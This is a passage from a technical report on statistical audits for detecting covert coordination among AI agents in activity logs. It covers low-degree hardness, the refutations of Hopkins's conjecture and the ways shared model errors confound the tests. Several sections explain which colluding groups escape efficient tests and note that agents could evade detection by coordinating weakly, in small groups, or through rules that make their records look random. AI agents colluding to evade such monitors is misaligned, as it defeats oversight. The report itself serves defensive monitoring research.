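The largest-pair test corresponds to products that stay with one pair of agents for many rounds. Over r rounds, such a product has mean ρ^r · k²/n², and the products for all pairs and all choices of r rounds contribute about

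[(mρ²)^r / r!] × k⁴/(2n²).

Setting r = 1 gives A and r = 2 gives B. Summing over all values of r gives about e^(mρ²) · k⁴/(2n²). For a group much smaller than √n, k⁴/(2n²) is tiny, and the exponential can offset it only when mρ² is of order log n, so ρ must be of order √(log n/m), which is the pair test's level. The largest terms have r close to mρ², so their degree is of order log n, and a method restricted to products of two or four entries would miss them.

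For ten agents in the running example, the total for pairs reaches 1 when ρ is about 0.10, but the pair test detects half of such groups only once ρ reaches 0.13. Part of the difference comes from rare logs, which raise the advantage at values of ρ too low for any test to succeed.

Proving that the advantage stays bounded also requires controlling every other product up to degree D. Some of these are easy to control. If agents i and j share one round and j and l share another, the products contribute 2A√B, which is small whenever A and B are. Products with four agents in a single round contribute 3A²/(2m), which is smaller still.

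The difficult products involve a small set of z agents, with a different pair from the set in each of r rounds. They contribute up to about

[(z(z − 1)mρ²/2)^r / r!] × (k²/n)^z / z!.

Adding agents to the set makes the first factor larger, because there are more pairs to choose from, and the second factor smaller, because all z agents have to be in the group. With no limit on the degree, r can be as large as necessary, so sets of nearly k agents contribute most of the total, which grows once ρ is of order √(log n/(mk)), the scan test's level. With a degree near log n, the product has too few rounds to compensate for so many agents, and only small sets contribute much. The gap between the efficient tests and the scan therefore comes from the cap on the degree.

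### Trading running time for sensitivity

*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) bounds all the terms for the spiked covariance model. It also gives algorithms with running times between those of the fast tests and the exhaustive scan. Members of the group in this model move in random directions, so the sum test can't detect them and the term A doesn't arise. This should hardly matter for groups well below √n, because the sum test is weaker than the pair test at those sizes.

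Their detection algorithm doesn't look for the whole group. It checks every set of ℓ agents, with every choice of directions, and reports the largest variance it finds. If ℓ is much smaller than k, this is far quicker than checking all sets of size k, and the group contains many sets of ℓ members, any one of which would give it away. There are at most (2n)^ℓ candidates. Rewritten for the correlated group, their condition for success when θ is at most 1 is

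ρ ≥ 5√(log n/(mℓ)), with ℓ no larger than k.

The group's size, k, matters only as an upper limit on ℓ. At the smallest ℓ, the search takes about as much computation as the pair test, and at ℓ = k it is the full scan.

The same approach also identifies the members. The algorithm splits the log in half and finds the best set of ℓ agents in the first half. In the second half, it measures how strongly each agent's record varies with that set's total, and keeps the agents above a cut-off. If the constants in the condition are somewhat larger, this recovers the entire group and each member's direction relative to the others, failing with probability at most 6n^(−3/2).

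The constant 5 simplifies the proof but is looser than necessary. The figures below apply the scan test's sharper bound to small sets in the running example, for a group of ten or more whose members move in the same direction. The first row is the ordinary pair test.

| Agents per set | Sets to check | Detectable ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁷ | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.14 |
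| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10³³ | 0.074 |

Adding one agent to each set multiplies the number of possible sets by a thousand or more. To detect a correlation half as strong, an auditor needs sets roughly four times as large, which raises the running time to about its fourth power.

Ding and colleagues then show that low-degree polynomials can't do much better. In the report's terms, the advantage at degree D stays bounded if ρ is at most 1/√(mD) and the group's signal is below about 0.58 times the eigenvalue threshold. Their algorithm with ℓ = D succeeds at ρ = 5√(log n/(mD)). The two levels of ρ differ by a factor of 5√(log n), which hardly matters for finding the power of n or m that governs the problem. The gap is similarly small for every running time between polynomial and exhaustive search.

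The factor matters for an actual log. With 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds, it is about 15. Taking D = log n, the theorem covers correlations up to about 0.010. Under the same sharper bound as in the table, the scan needs a correlation of about 0.074 for a group of ten and 0.023 for a group of 100. At this size, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the correlations that the scan can detect and the efficient tests can't. The evidence concerns how the thresholds scale in large logs.

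Planted cliques of size near √n show a similar trade-off. In Kunisky and Mao's table of running times for their algorithms, a clique of size 0.30√n takes time of about n^2.37, one of size 0.15√n about n^3.25, and one of size 0.076√n about n^4.20. Halving the clique size multiplies the running time by nearly n.

### The method's record on other problems

Much of the confidence in low-degree polynomials comes from problems where researchers already had good algorithms to compare them with. When a planted clique is larger than √n by a factor of a fixed power of n, the edge count, a polynomial of degree 1, is enough to detect it. When the clique is smaller than √n by such a factor, Wein reports that polynomials of degree much below (log n)² fail even at weak detection. This threshold is consistent with the exhaustive method, which looks for cliques of order log n vertices. Such cliques have order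 (log n)² edges, so the corresponding polynomial should have about that degree, though nobody has yet written down a proof that it succeeds.

A less familiar example is a pair of networks with the same n members, such as the accounts of the same people on two platforms with the names removed. A test must decide whether the networks are unrelated (the null model) or whether a hidden matching pairs up the accounts, with correlation ρ between the links of matched accounts (the planted model). The best efficient tests for sparse networks count how often each small tree (a connected pattern without loops) occurs in both networks, and they work when ρ² is above 0.338, or ρ above about 0.58.

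The low-degree calculation gives the same number. *Low-Degree Hardness of Detection for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (Ding, Du and Li, 2023) computes the planted means, and its formula implies that each pattern with e edges adds ρ^(2e) to the squared advantage. The number of different trees with e edges grows roughly like (1/0.338)^e, so the trees' total contribution stays bounded when ρ² is below 0.338 and grows without limit above it. The full proof first excludes rare networks with unusually dense patches, which inflate the advantage without making detection easier. It then shows that polynomials of moderate degree fail up to the correlation at which the known algorithms start to work.

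A third case is community detection in the stochastic block model, where members of a network belong to hidden communities and link at different rates within and between them. The best known running time jumps from polynomial to almost fully exponential at a precise signal strength, the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and low-degree polynomials stop working at the same point. Wein lists dozens of other problems where the limits of low-degree polynomials match those of the best known algorithms, though for some of them only part of the comparison is complete. In all three examples, the algorithms were known before the low-degree limits, so the agreement is better evidence that the method explains known barriers than that it can predict new ones.

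### What an auditor would conclude

The consequences for audits of AI agents are again an inference. If the evidence is right, a group of well under √n agents should stay hidden from every efficient test on the log when its correlation is well below √(log n/m). The log may contain enough information to reveal the group, but only to a search that takes far too long. A clean result from the efficient tests would then rule out strongly correlated groups and large ones, but not small, weakly correlated ones. Agents that wanted to avoid detection could exploit this by acting together less often or in smaller groups.

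They would also advise the auditor to spend money on longer logs before computing. In the example, searching all sets of five agents lowers the detectable correlation from 0.19 to 0.12, but requires checking 8.3 × 10¹⁷ sets. The ordinary pair test also reaches 0.12 with about 2,750 rounds instead of 1,000, provided the agents keep behaving the same way for that long. Wein similarly argues that if even an idealised version of a statistical problem is hard, the real one is probably no easier, and that effort is better spent making it easier, for instance by collecting more data.

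## The case that the hardness evidence is weaker than it looks

The low-degree calculation for a correlated group shows that tests based on low-degree polynomials fail. To conclude that every fast test fails, an auditor also needs a general rule linking these tests to all polynomial-time algorithms. Hopkins's 2018 conjecture was the most careful statement of such a rule, and it is false. Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the hardness evidence.

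### Hopkins's conjecture and its conditions

The conjecture is mainly about data with one entry for every pair of n objects, such as the edges of a graph, though it also allows single objects, triples and larger sets of fixed size. It has four conditions:

- The null model is simple: all entries are independent and have the same distribution.
- The planted model is symmetric, so renaming the n objects doesn't change it.
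- The low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, high enough to cover the top-eigenvalue test.
- The test sees a noisy version of the planted data, in which fresh draws from the null model replace a small, fixed fraction of the entries.

If all four conditions hold, then according to the conjecture no polynomial-time test can tell the noisy planted data from null data with an error rate that goes to zero. A test that was right 90% of the time would not contradict the conjecture.

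The noise condition excludes methods that depend on exact algebraic relations. Suppose 1,000 agents each post a 0 or a 1 in each of 1,100 rounds, and 20 of them arrange their bits so that their sum is even in every round. Any 19 of the 20 look like independent coin tosses, so no two agents are correlated. A calculation like the one for correlated groups gives polynomials of degree below 400 an advantage of less than 0.4, even though 400 is far above log n, which is about 7. But Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the group in about a billion bit operations. It looks for a set of agents whose bits have an even sum in every round, and with 100 more rounds than agents, such a set almost never arises by chance. If coin tosses replace just 1% of the bits, however, the group's sum will be odd in about 100 rounds and elimination will find nothing.

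The standard example is a system of equations in n unknown bits, with three unknowns in each equation. Wein explains that Gaussian elimination can tell a solvable system from a random one once there are many more than n equations, whereas low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2). If a small fixed fraction of the equations are wrong, researchers believe the problem really is hard below n^(3/2). Lattice methods, which search for short vectors in a regular grid of points, can also succeed where low-degree polynomials fail, but they too tolerate very little noise. They can find a hidden vector of +1s and −1s in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space for every d up to n − 1, while low-degree polynomials need d to be well below √n.

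The symmetry condition is needed because of a counterexample built from error-correcting codes. A code is a list of permitted strings, called codewords, that are far enough apart for a decoder to undo a limited number of errors. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) uses a code in which any set of fewer than n/30 bits from a random codeword looks like fair coin tosses, so the advantage is zero below degree n/30. A fast test can still run the decoder and check whether the data are close to a codeword, which random strings almost never are. This test works despite noise because the decoder corrects errors, but it would fail if the bits were shuffled, because decoding depends on their order.

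The same paper shows that Hopkins chose the wrong kind of noise for real-valued data. The digits of a single real number can store both a code symbol and its position in the codeword, so a shuffled list can be put back in order. Hopkins's noise replaces a few entries, which leaves most of these numbers intact. Holmgren and Wein proposed adding a little normal noise to every entry instead.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, by Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari, gives the clearest example of why the null model needs to be simple. Its null model produces random matrices with no positive eigenvalues, and its planted model adds one very small positive eigenvalue. Polynomials up to a degree of about n^(1/3) can't detect the difference, but computing the top eigenvalue reveals it, even after noise is added. Low-degree polynomials can reproduce the top-eigenvalue test only when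 the planted eigenvalue exceeds the others by a fixed percentage.

The correlated-group model meets most of these conditions. Its null model consists of independent normal draws. Mixing in fresh noise, so that each record X becomes √(1 − δ)·X + √δ·Z, only lowers the correlation from ρ to (1 − δ)ρ. With δ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.09, which hardly changes the problem. The symmetry condition is less straightforward, because a log has agents along one side and rounds along the other. Holmgren and Wein note that the closely related spiked model satisfies only a mild generalisation of that condition. Planted clique, which provides the other half of the hardness evidence, doesn't meet the noise condition, since replacing a fixed fraction of edges destroys a large clique. Wein treats the success of lattice methods as a warning about noiseless problems of this kind.

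### How the conjecture fell

The conjecture lasted about seven years, until Buhai and colleagues refuted a broader form of it in 2025, which linked degree D to running times of roughly n^D. They hide the values of a secret polynomial p in a graph. Half of the vertices each encode a point α and the value p(α) in binary, through their edges to a set of about 2 log₂ n special vertices. All other edges are decided by coin tosses, and a final shuffle hides the vertices' identities.

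Fewer than d values do not determine a polynomial with d unknown coefficients, so any d − 1 edges look like coin tosses. Here d can be almost as large as n, so the broader conjecture implied a nearly exponential running time. But given the special vertices and their order, a decoder can recover the polynomial p even when noise has corrupted most of its values. Trying every choice and ordering of those vertices takes time n^(O(log n)), which is more than polynomial time but far less than the conjecture implied.

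Buhai and colleagues also found a polynomial-time test for a version with rectangular data, in which two sides of a three-way table are so short that there are few orderings to try. This refuted the natural extension of the conjecture to rectangular data about a year before the original conjecture failed. An agent log is also rectangular, although it is a two-way table.

Songtao Mao disproved the original, polynomial-time form in July 2026, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. The proof builds a graph as follows, with all arithmetic modulo 2:

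1. Give each of the n vertices a secret string of bits whose length is proportional to log n.
2. Choose K polynomials in these bits, each of degree at most r, where r is a fixed number of at least 3 and K is of order (log n)^r. (The set of all polynomials up to a given degree is known as a Reed–Muller code.) Their values at vertex i's string form a vector vᵢ of K bits.
3. Toss a coin C(a, b) for every pair of positions a < b in these vectors. Join vertices i and j if the sum of C(a, b) × [vᵢ(a)vⱼ(b) + vᵢ(b)vⱼ(a)] over all pairs of positions is 1.
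4. Shuffle the names of the vertices.

Mao shows that a suitable choice of strings and polynomials makes every set of up to some multiple of (log n)^(r−1) vectors linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a sum of others.

Small sets of edges therefore look random. Any t edges involve at most 2t vertices, and if 2t is within the limit, those vertices' vectors are linearly independent. In the simplest case, each vector has a single 1 in a position of its own, so each edge is one of the coins. A change of coordinates turns every other linearly independent set into this case. The t edges are thus independent fair coin tosses, as in a random graph. Every polynomial of degree up to t has the same mean in both models, so the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree of order (log n)^(r−1), which is at least (log n)².

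The graph as a whole is far from random because, apart from the shuffle, about K²/2 coins determine roughly n²/2 edges. Mao's test detects this by choosing a number of "anchor" vertices proportional to log n, along with √n other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it records which anchors the vertex is connected to as a column of bits. It then extends the column with the products of up to s of those bits, where s is also proportional to log n. It uses Gaussian elimination to find the rank of the matrix formed by these columns, which is the number of linearly independent columns.

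In a random graph, all √n columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In the planted graph, each edge to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's secret string, so a product of s such edges has degree at most rs. With suitable constants, there are fewer than n^(1/4) linearly independent polynomials of that degree, so the columns span fewer than n^(1/4) dimensions.

Noise doesn't hide this structure if its rate is a small enough constant. A column stays intact when noise replaces none of its edges to the anchors. With 40 anchors and 1% of edges replaced, for example, about two-thirds of the columns stay intact. As long as more than n^(1/4) columns are intact, some of them must be sums of others, whatever the damaged columns contain. In the example of the 20 agents, a little noise broke the relation because it had to hold across all 1,100 rounds. Mao's test needs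 only short columns, many of which stay intact.

The test takes time of order n², the same as reading the graph once. A variant inspects only about n^(1/4) log n edges. If each edge is given a random size and a sign determined by its bit, the example becomes one with independent normal entries under the null model, so the conjecture still fails with Holmgren and Wein's corrected noise.

A third construction uses codes, like the first two, but tolerates much more noise. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) considers systems of equations in which every small set of equations involves many different unknowns. Researchers had long suspected that this property alone made noisy systems hard to tell from random ones, and low-degree polynomials do fail on them. The paper constructs systems with this property that a test can recognise in time polynomial in the number of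 equations, even when a third of the answers are wrong. These systems are not symmetric, so Hopkins's conjecture doesn't cover them, but they show that noise alone doesn't make the low-degree prediction reliable.

### What a vanishing advantage does imply

Even an advantage of exactly zero means only that each low-degree polynomial has the same average in both models. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that another feature of a polynomial's values might still separate the models. They prove three results about when this can't happen.

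The strongest result concerns strings of n bits whose order carries no information. Suppose tests of degree up to a large enough multiple of log n have squared advantage at most δ, and noise replaces a fraction ε of the bits. Then the planted and null distributions differ by at most a constant times (δ + 1/√n)/ε². When δ is small, no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. Only the number of 1s matters in such a string, so the proof can reduce the problem to one dimension. This result also needs the noise. A random string with an even number of 1s passes every check on n − 1 or fewer bits, but counting all its 1s distinguishes it from a uniformly random string about half the time.

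This result would apply to an auditor who has only a list with one bit per agent, but not to one who has a full log and can compare the same agents across rounds.

Their second result is about lists of n real numbers, which are independent normal draws under the null model. If the advantage is small enough, noisy planted data and null data give almost the same joint distribution for all symmetric polynomials up to degree k. The advantage has to be smaller for larger k, and k can't exceed a small multiple of log n/log log n. Hsieh and colleagues see a barrier to extending the result to degree log n, because they don't expect polynomials of that degree to behave like normal variables even under the null model.

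The third result, for symmetric matrices with normal entries, comes closest to the audit problem. A signed subgraph count multiplies the matrix entries along the edges of a small pattern, such as a triangle, and sums these products over every place the pattern fits. Hsieh and colleagues prove that if the advantage vanishes up to a degree of at least log n × log log n, then no single count of a fixed connected pattern can distinguish noisy planted data from null data. They apply this to a hidden direction involving n^0.4 of the n coordinates, with signal strength n^0.3. Exhaustive search needs a strength of only about n^0.2, while all known efficient algorithms need about n^0.4. The theorem therefore rules out fixed-pattern counts at a signal strength inside the statistical-computational gap.

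However, this general theorem doesn't yet rule out the tests an auditor would try first, such as eigenvalue tests and tests based on the largest entry. Hsieh and colleagues say that ruling those out would require patterns whose size grows like log n. Other proofs do show that these particular tests fail below their thresholds.

*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves a stronger conclusion for sparse networks. The null model is a random graph whose vertices have about c connections on average, and the planted model adds a fixed pattern at a random place. The result depends on the pattern's treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Treewidth is 1 for any tree with at least one edge and k − 1 for a clique of k vertices.

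If c is above 1, the advantage vanishes up to degree D, and the treewidth is much smaller than D/log n, then no test of any kind can find the pattern once any fixed rate of noise is added. When c is at most 1, the same holds for any treewidth, provided D is much larger than log n. The proof cuts a large pattern into pieces small enough for low-degree polynomials to test. Each vertex shared between pieces multiplies the bound by n, but noise weakens the signal from every edge, which outweighs those factors if the pieces share few vertices.

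Some condition of this kind is necessary. For large enough c, Chen and Li construct patterns whose advantage vanishes up to degree (log n)² but which a test with unlimited computing time can still detect after noise. Their theorem might apply to a record of which agents contacted which, if the hidden pattern were a chain or a tree, though this is an inference because the paper doesn't discuss agents. The theorem doesn't apply to the dense table of correlations computed from a log.

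The bit-string theorem and Chen and Li's theorem both show that no test works, fast or slow, so they can hold only where there is no gap between fast and slow tests. Results like these can't be extended to the gap itself, because the scan test finds small, weakly correlated groups there.

### Two readings of the evidence

Defenders of the low-degree method point out that the examples that refuted Hopkins's conjecture are artificial, because they have an algebraic code deliberately built into the data, which the fast test exploits. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise, but nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this. The method's record on ordinary statistical problems is intact. Wein calls it "a resounding success", and Chen and Li, writing after both refutations, list planted clique, sparse principal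 component analysis and many other problems whose thresholds it predicted correctly. Wein also mentions a recent proof that, if the planted clique conjecture is true, low-degree tests for cliques are optimal in a precise sense.

Low-degree polynomials can also fail on problems that don't involve a code. One is broadcasting on trees, in which a label passes from the root of a tree to its leaves with random errors, and the task is to infer the root's label from the leaves. Belief propagation, a fast and widely used algorithm, does this as well as possible, even in cases where low-degree polynomials fail. Hopkins's conjecture doesn't cover this problem, because it is a recovery problem, but it is hardly artificial. Wein also describes trouble with heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are common, as they could well be in agents' prices or message counts. If a distribution's higher moments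 are infinite, many polynomials have no finite mean or variance, and the advantage loses its meaning.

Buhai and colleagues think it unlikely that any single calculation can capture all efficient algorithms. They regard decades of failed attempts to solve planted clique efficiently as perhaps the strongest available evidence that it is hard. A new problem has no such history, so a vanishing advantage is most of the evidence for its hardness, and they recommend "significant caution".

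On this view, the hardness evidence is stronger for correlated groups than for most new problems, because researchers have studied sparse principal component analysis for years. Brennan and Bresler's reduction from planted clique also doesn't depend on Hopkins's conjecture, so the refutations don't affect it. The critics' argument is much stronger against applying the method to other forms of coordination that nobody has studied.

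The reduction depends on planted clique, and long-standing assumptions have become less secure. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each presented a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The hypothesis, a foundation of theoretical computer science for almost 30 years, was that certain logic puzzles require exponential time in the worst case. Disproving it doesn't provide a fast algorithm for finding hidden cliques in random graphs, and Chen and Li still counted planted clique among the method's correct predictions nine days later. But much of the evidence that planted clique is hard is that nobody has found a better algorithm, and AI systems are now searching too. Mao's counterexample is partly the work of AI systems. GPT 5.4 had responded that an early version of the approach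 couldn't succeed, and discussions with GPT 5.6 then led to the final construction.

### What a failed test means in an audit

For an auditor, a failed low-degree test could mean either a calculation showing that the advantage is small for some type of coordination or a test that raises no alarm when run on an actual log.

The calculation doesn't rule out an efficient test. In Mao's example the advantage is zero, yet a test that takes no longer than reading the data succeeds. Other evidence suggests that correlated groups are hard to detect, but it applies only to the shared-signal model and closely related models.

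The counterexamples are artificial, but that is also less reassuring in an audit than in ordinary statistics. A medical dataset is unlikely to contain a hidden Reed–Muller code, but agents that want to avoid detection could choose a rule precisely because it makes small sets of their records look random. Depending on the rule, a specialised test might expose the agents quickly, or there might be no practical test. A low-degree calculation can't distinguish these cases.

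A test that raises no alarm doesn't show that the agents are independent either. The pair test, for example, can't detect a group like the 20 agents whose bits always have an even sum, because every pair in that group is uncorrelated. The auditor can report which kinds of group the test would probably have found, at what strength of correlation and with what rate of false alarms.

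## The case that the assumption of independence fails first

An auditor can quote a false-alarm rate only if the null model describes innocent agents correctly. All the thresholds so far assume that unconnected agents are independent of one another and that each round is independent of the last. If real agents break these assumptions, a better algorithm doesn't help much, because it detects weaker correlations, and innocent causes probably produce many more weak correlations than strong ones.

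### How much separate models already agree

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models would often agree just by being right. Their data came from two public multiple-choice leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard agreed more often than chance predicts, as did 97.5% of pairs on the second.

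Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. An auditor who saw two agents match this closely would probably suspect a secret channel.

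Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy in a different way. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Independent models score 0. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that κ rises with accuracy. Both this measure and the random-choice baseline treat all wrong options as equally tempting. Some wrong answers are more attractive than others, so even unrelated test-takers would probably agree more than these baselines predict.

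The calculations for an audit need an ordinary correlation coefficient, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides one. Nine models from seven families were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To test how much of this came from some items being harder, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within each group. The correlation after shuffling was only 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original figure. The groups were broad, so other features of the items may explain more.

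Using models from different developers doesn't remove the correlation. In Kohli's data, the mean correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a larger difference among 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, and the errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

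Agents choosing actions can agree even more closely. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put four copies of a model in a group and asked each whether to participate in an activity. The copies couldn't communicate, and the group did best if about a third of them participated. Each prompt contained a random identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a number and participate if it was in the lowest third of its range.

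When each copy had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as if the copies had chosen independently. When all four copies had the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The reported losses imply a pairwise correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The average participation rate barely changed, so inspecting one agent at a time would not reveal the correlation. Telling the copies to choose at random and independently of the others still left 61% and 69% of groups unanimous.

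### What a background correlation does to each test

In the experiments above, all the models received the same input. Agents that do different jobs for different customers should be less correlated, and nobody seems to have measured by how much. But some of the tests fail even when the correlation is tiny. Suppose every pair of agents, whether or not they belong to the hidden group, has a background correlation r.

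A background correlation of r between every pair of the n agents adds r × n(n − 1) to the variance of the sum test's total. A hidden group of k agents with correlation ρ adds ρ × k(k − 1), so the background adds as much as the group when r is about (k/n)²ρ. In the running example of 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds, a group of 500 reaches the test's cut-off at ρ = 0.0054. A background correlation of 0.000013 has the same effect, and Kohli's 0.39 is about 29,000 times as large. If all the agents answered the same question in just one round, with a correlation of 0.39, the variance estimate would rise by about 39,000 on average. The estimate should be 10,000 if the agents are independent, and the cut-off is 11,340.

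Knowing r exactly doesn't solve the problem. At r = 0.01, the total has a variance of about 1.01 million, and three standard deviations of sampling error come to about 135,000, so the group of 500 would need ρ = 0.54 to stand out. At r = 0.39, the test would miss the group even if its members were perfectly correlated.

In the eigenvalue test, equal weights on all n agents now give a variance of about 1 + rn, while equal weights on the group give about 1 + ρk. Once r exceeds kρ/n, the largest eigenvalue therefore comes from the background correlation, though the group still has a smaller eigenvalue of its own. At the test's threshold, where kρ = √(n/m), this happens at r = 1/√(nm), or 0.0003 in the example, whatever the size of the group.

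The largest-pair test is much less sensitive to background correlation, because it doesn't add up many small correlations. If every pair has the same background correlation r, the test's cut-off rises by about r, for example from 0.19 to 0.20. The scan test's cut-off also rises by about r as long as kr is well below 1.

The background correlation is unlikely to be the same for every pair. The correlations between Kohli's nine models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The highest, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 0.21 above the mean, more than the pair test's margin of 0.19. If 1,000 agents ran on each of these two models and behaved like Kohli's judges, a million innocent pairs would have a correlation that high.

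### Rounds that depend on one another

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes agents whose rounds are far from independent. Fifty agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, repeatedly chose between two identical roads, and a road became slower as more agents used it. The agents couldn't send messages, but each saw its own travel times for the last five days and, in some versions, a daily broadcast.

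Without a broadcast, 99% of the agents switched roads each day, so the crowd moved back and forth. In another version, the broadcast named the emptier road and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the agents then crowded onto one road, and they were still doing so in round 100. A typical agent on the crowded road travelled for 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 if it alone had switched. Groups of people given the same warning kept splitting almost evenly between the roads.

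A correlation test would flag these agents immediately. They respond to one another indirectly, since each reacts to congestion that the others helped to cause, but they have no plan and they all lose time. The experiment shows that a common cause can be hard to distinguish from coordination when agents' actions change the inputs they later receive.

Dependence over time also makes chance correlations larger, even between agents that have nothing in common. Suppose an agent's number in one round has a correlation of 0.9 with its number in the next round, 0.81 with the one after, and so on. If two unconnected agents both behave this way, the products of their numbers h rounds apart have a correlation of 0.9^h × 0.9^h = 0.81^h. The variance of the average product is then larger than for independent rounds by a factor of

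1 + 2(0.81 + 0.81² + …) = (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5.

A log of 1,000 rounds therefore carries about as much information as 105 independent rounds. The pair test's threshold rises from 0.19 to about 0.59, and the sum test's threshold for the group of 500 from 0.0054 to 0.017. If the auditor kept the old pair threshold of 0.19, more than a million unconnected pairs would exceed it.

Agents that alternate are as much of a problem as agents that change slowly. If two unconnected agents each switched roads with probability 0.99 every day, their choices would match, or be exactly opposite, for long periods. By the same formula, 1,000 rounds would give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

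This failure is the easiest to repair. An auditor can predict each agent's number from that agent's recent numbers and test only the prediction errors. If only one of the two agents has a record that depends on its past, the products of their numbers are uncorrelated across rounds and no correction is needed.

### Removing the common factor

If all agents share one background influence, an auditor can subtract each round's average from every agent's number. Private noise almost cancels in an average of 10,000 agents, so the average follows the background closely. Unconnected agents are then nearly independent again, and the eigenvalue test works. The group of 500 loses about a twentieth of its signal, because its members make up a twentieth of the average.

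But the subtraction makes the sum test useless, because the numbers in every round now add up to zero whether or not there is a group. With a weak background, the best efficient threshold rises from the sum test's 0.0054 to about 0.0067 for a group of 500, and from 0.00034 to about 0.0020, nearly six times as high, for a group of 2,000.

Real agents won't all respond to the background equally, and there may be several backgrounds. The usual solution is to remove the few weighted sums that vary most. In Kohli's data, the largest eigenvalue is 4.17, close to the 4.13 that nine models with identical correlations of 0.39 would give. So one factor explains most of the average correlation, but it doesn't explain the large differences between pairs.

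An auditor can't tell from the log alone how many factors to remove. One who removes too few may flag 50 agents whose owner gave them the same prompt. But any colluding group strong enough for the eigenvalue test to detect is itself a factor, so an auditor who keeps removing factors will eventually remove that group too.

Even a null model with the right correlation for every pair could predict too few rounds in which nearly all agents act alike. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that, on open-ended tasks, all 67 models it examines fail together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations imply.

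### Conditioning on what the agents saw

An auditor who has the agents' inputs can use them instead of estimating the background from the log. Economists use this idea to look for rigged bids. In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed that competing firms' bids should be independent once the auditor accounts for publicly known influences on their costs, such as each firm's distance from the job. Their test predicts each firm's bids from these influences and checks whether two firms' prediction errors are correlated.

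Two agents' actions X and Y are conditionally independent given the inputs Z if, among rounds with the same inputs, knowing X doesn't help to predict Y. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test of this property can work in general when Z is continuous. If a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any given kind of conditional dependence at most 5% of the time. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the log and raising an alarm in a random 5% of audits. The result holds for any number of rounds, even if all the variables are bounded.

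Intuitively, a continuous input has unlimited detail, so some complicated rule linking digits far past the decimal point to the agents' actions could always explain their agreement. The agents in the identifier experiment did base their choices on the digits of an irrelevant number, the identifier, so an auditor who conditioned on everything else would have found unanimity with no innocent explanation.

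The theorem doesn't apply if the inputs take only a few values, because the auditor can then test for ordinary independence at each value. For continuous inputs, Shah and Peters propose a test that requires a weaker assumption than knowing the full distribution. The auditor predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors in each round, and checks whether the average product is far from zero. The test is valid if the product of the predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/m, so the auditor has to know enough about the agents to choose a method that predicts this well.

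Bajari and Ye's test has the same weakness. If the predictions miss a shared influence that accounts for 1% of each agent's variance, the prediction errors have a background correlation of about 0.01, which makes the sum test unreliable but not the pair test.

Collecting more rounds makes false alarms more likely here, although it helps when the problem is sampling noise. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows that if the prediction errors stay the same size while the log grows, a widely used test of this kind will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

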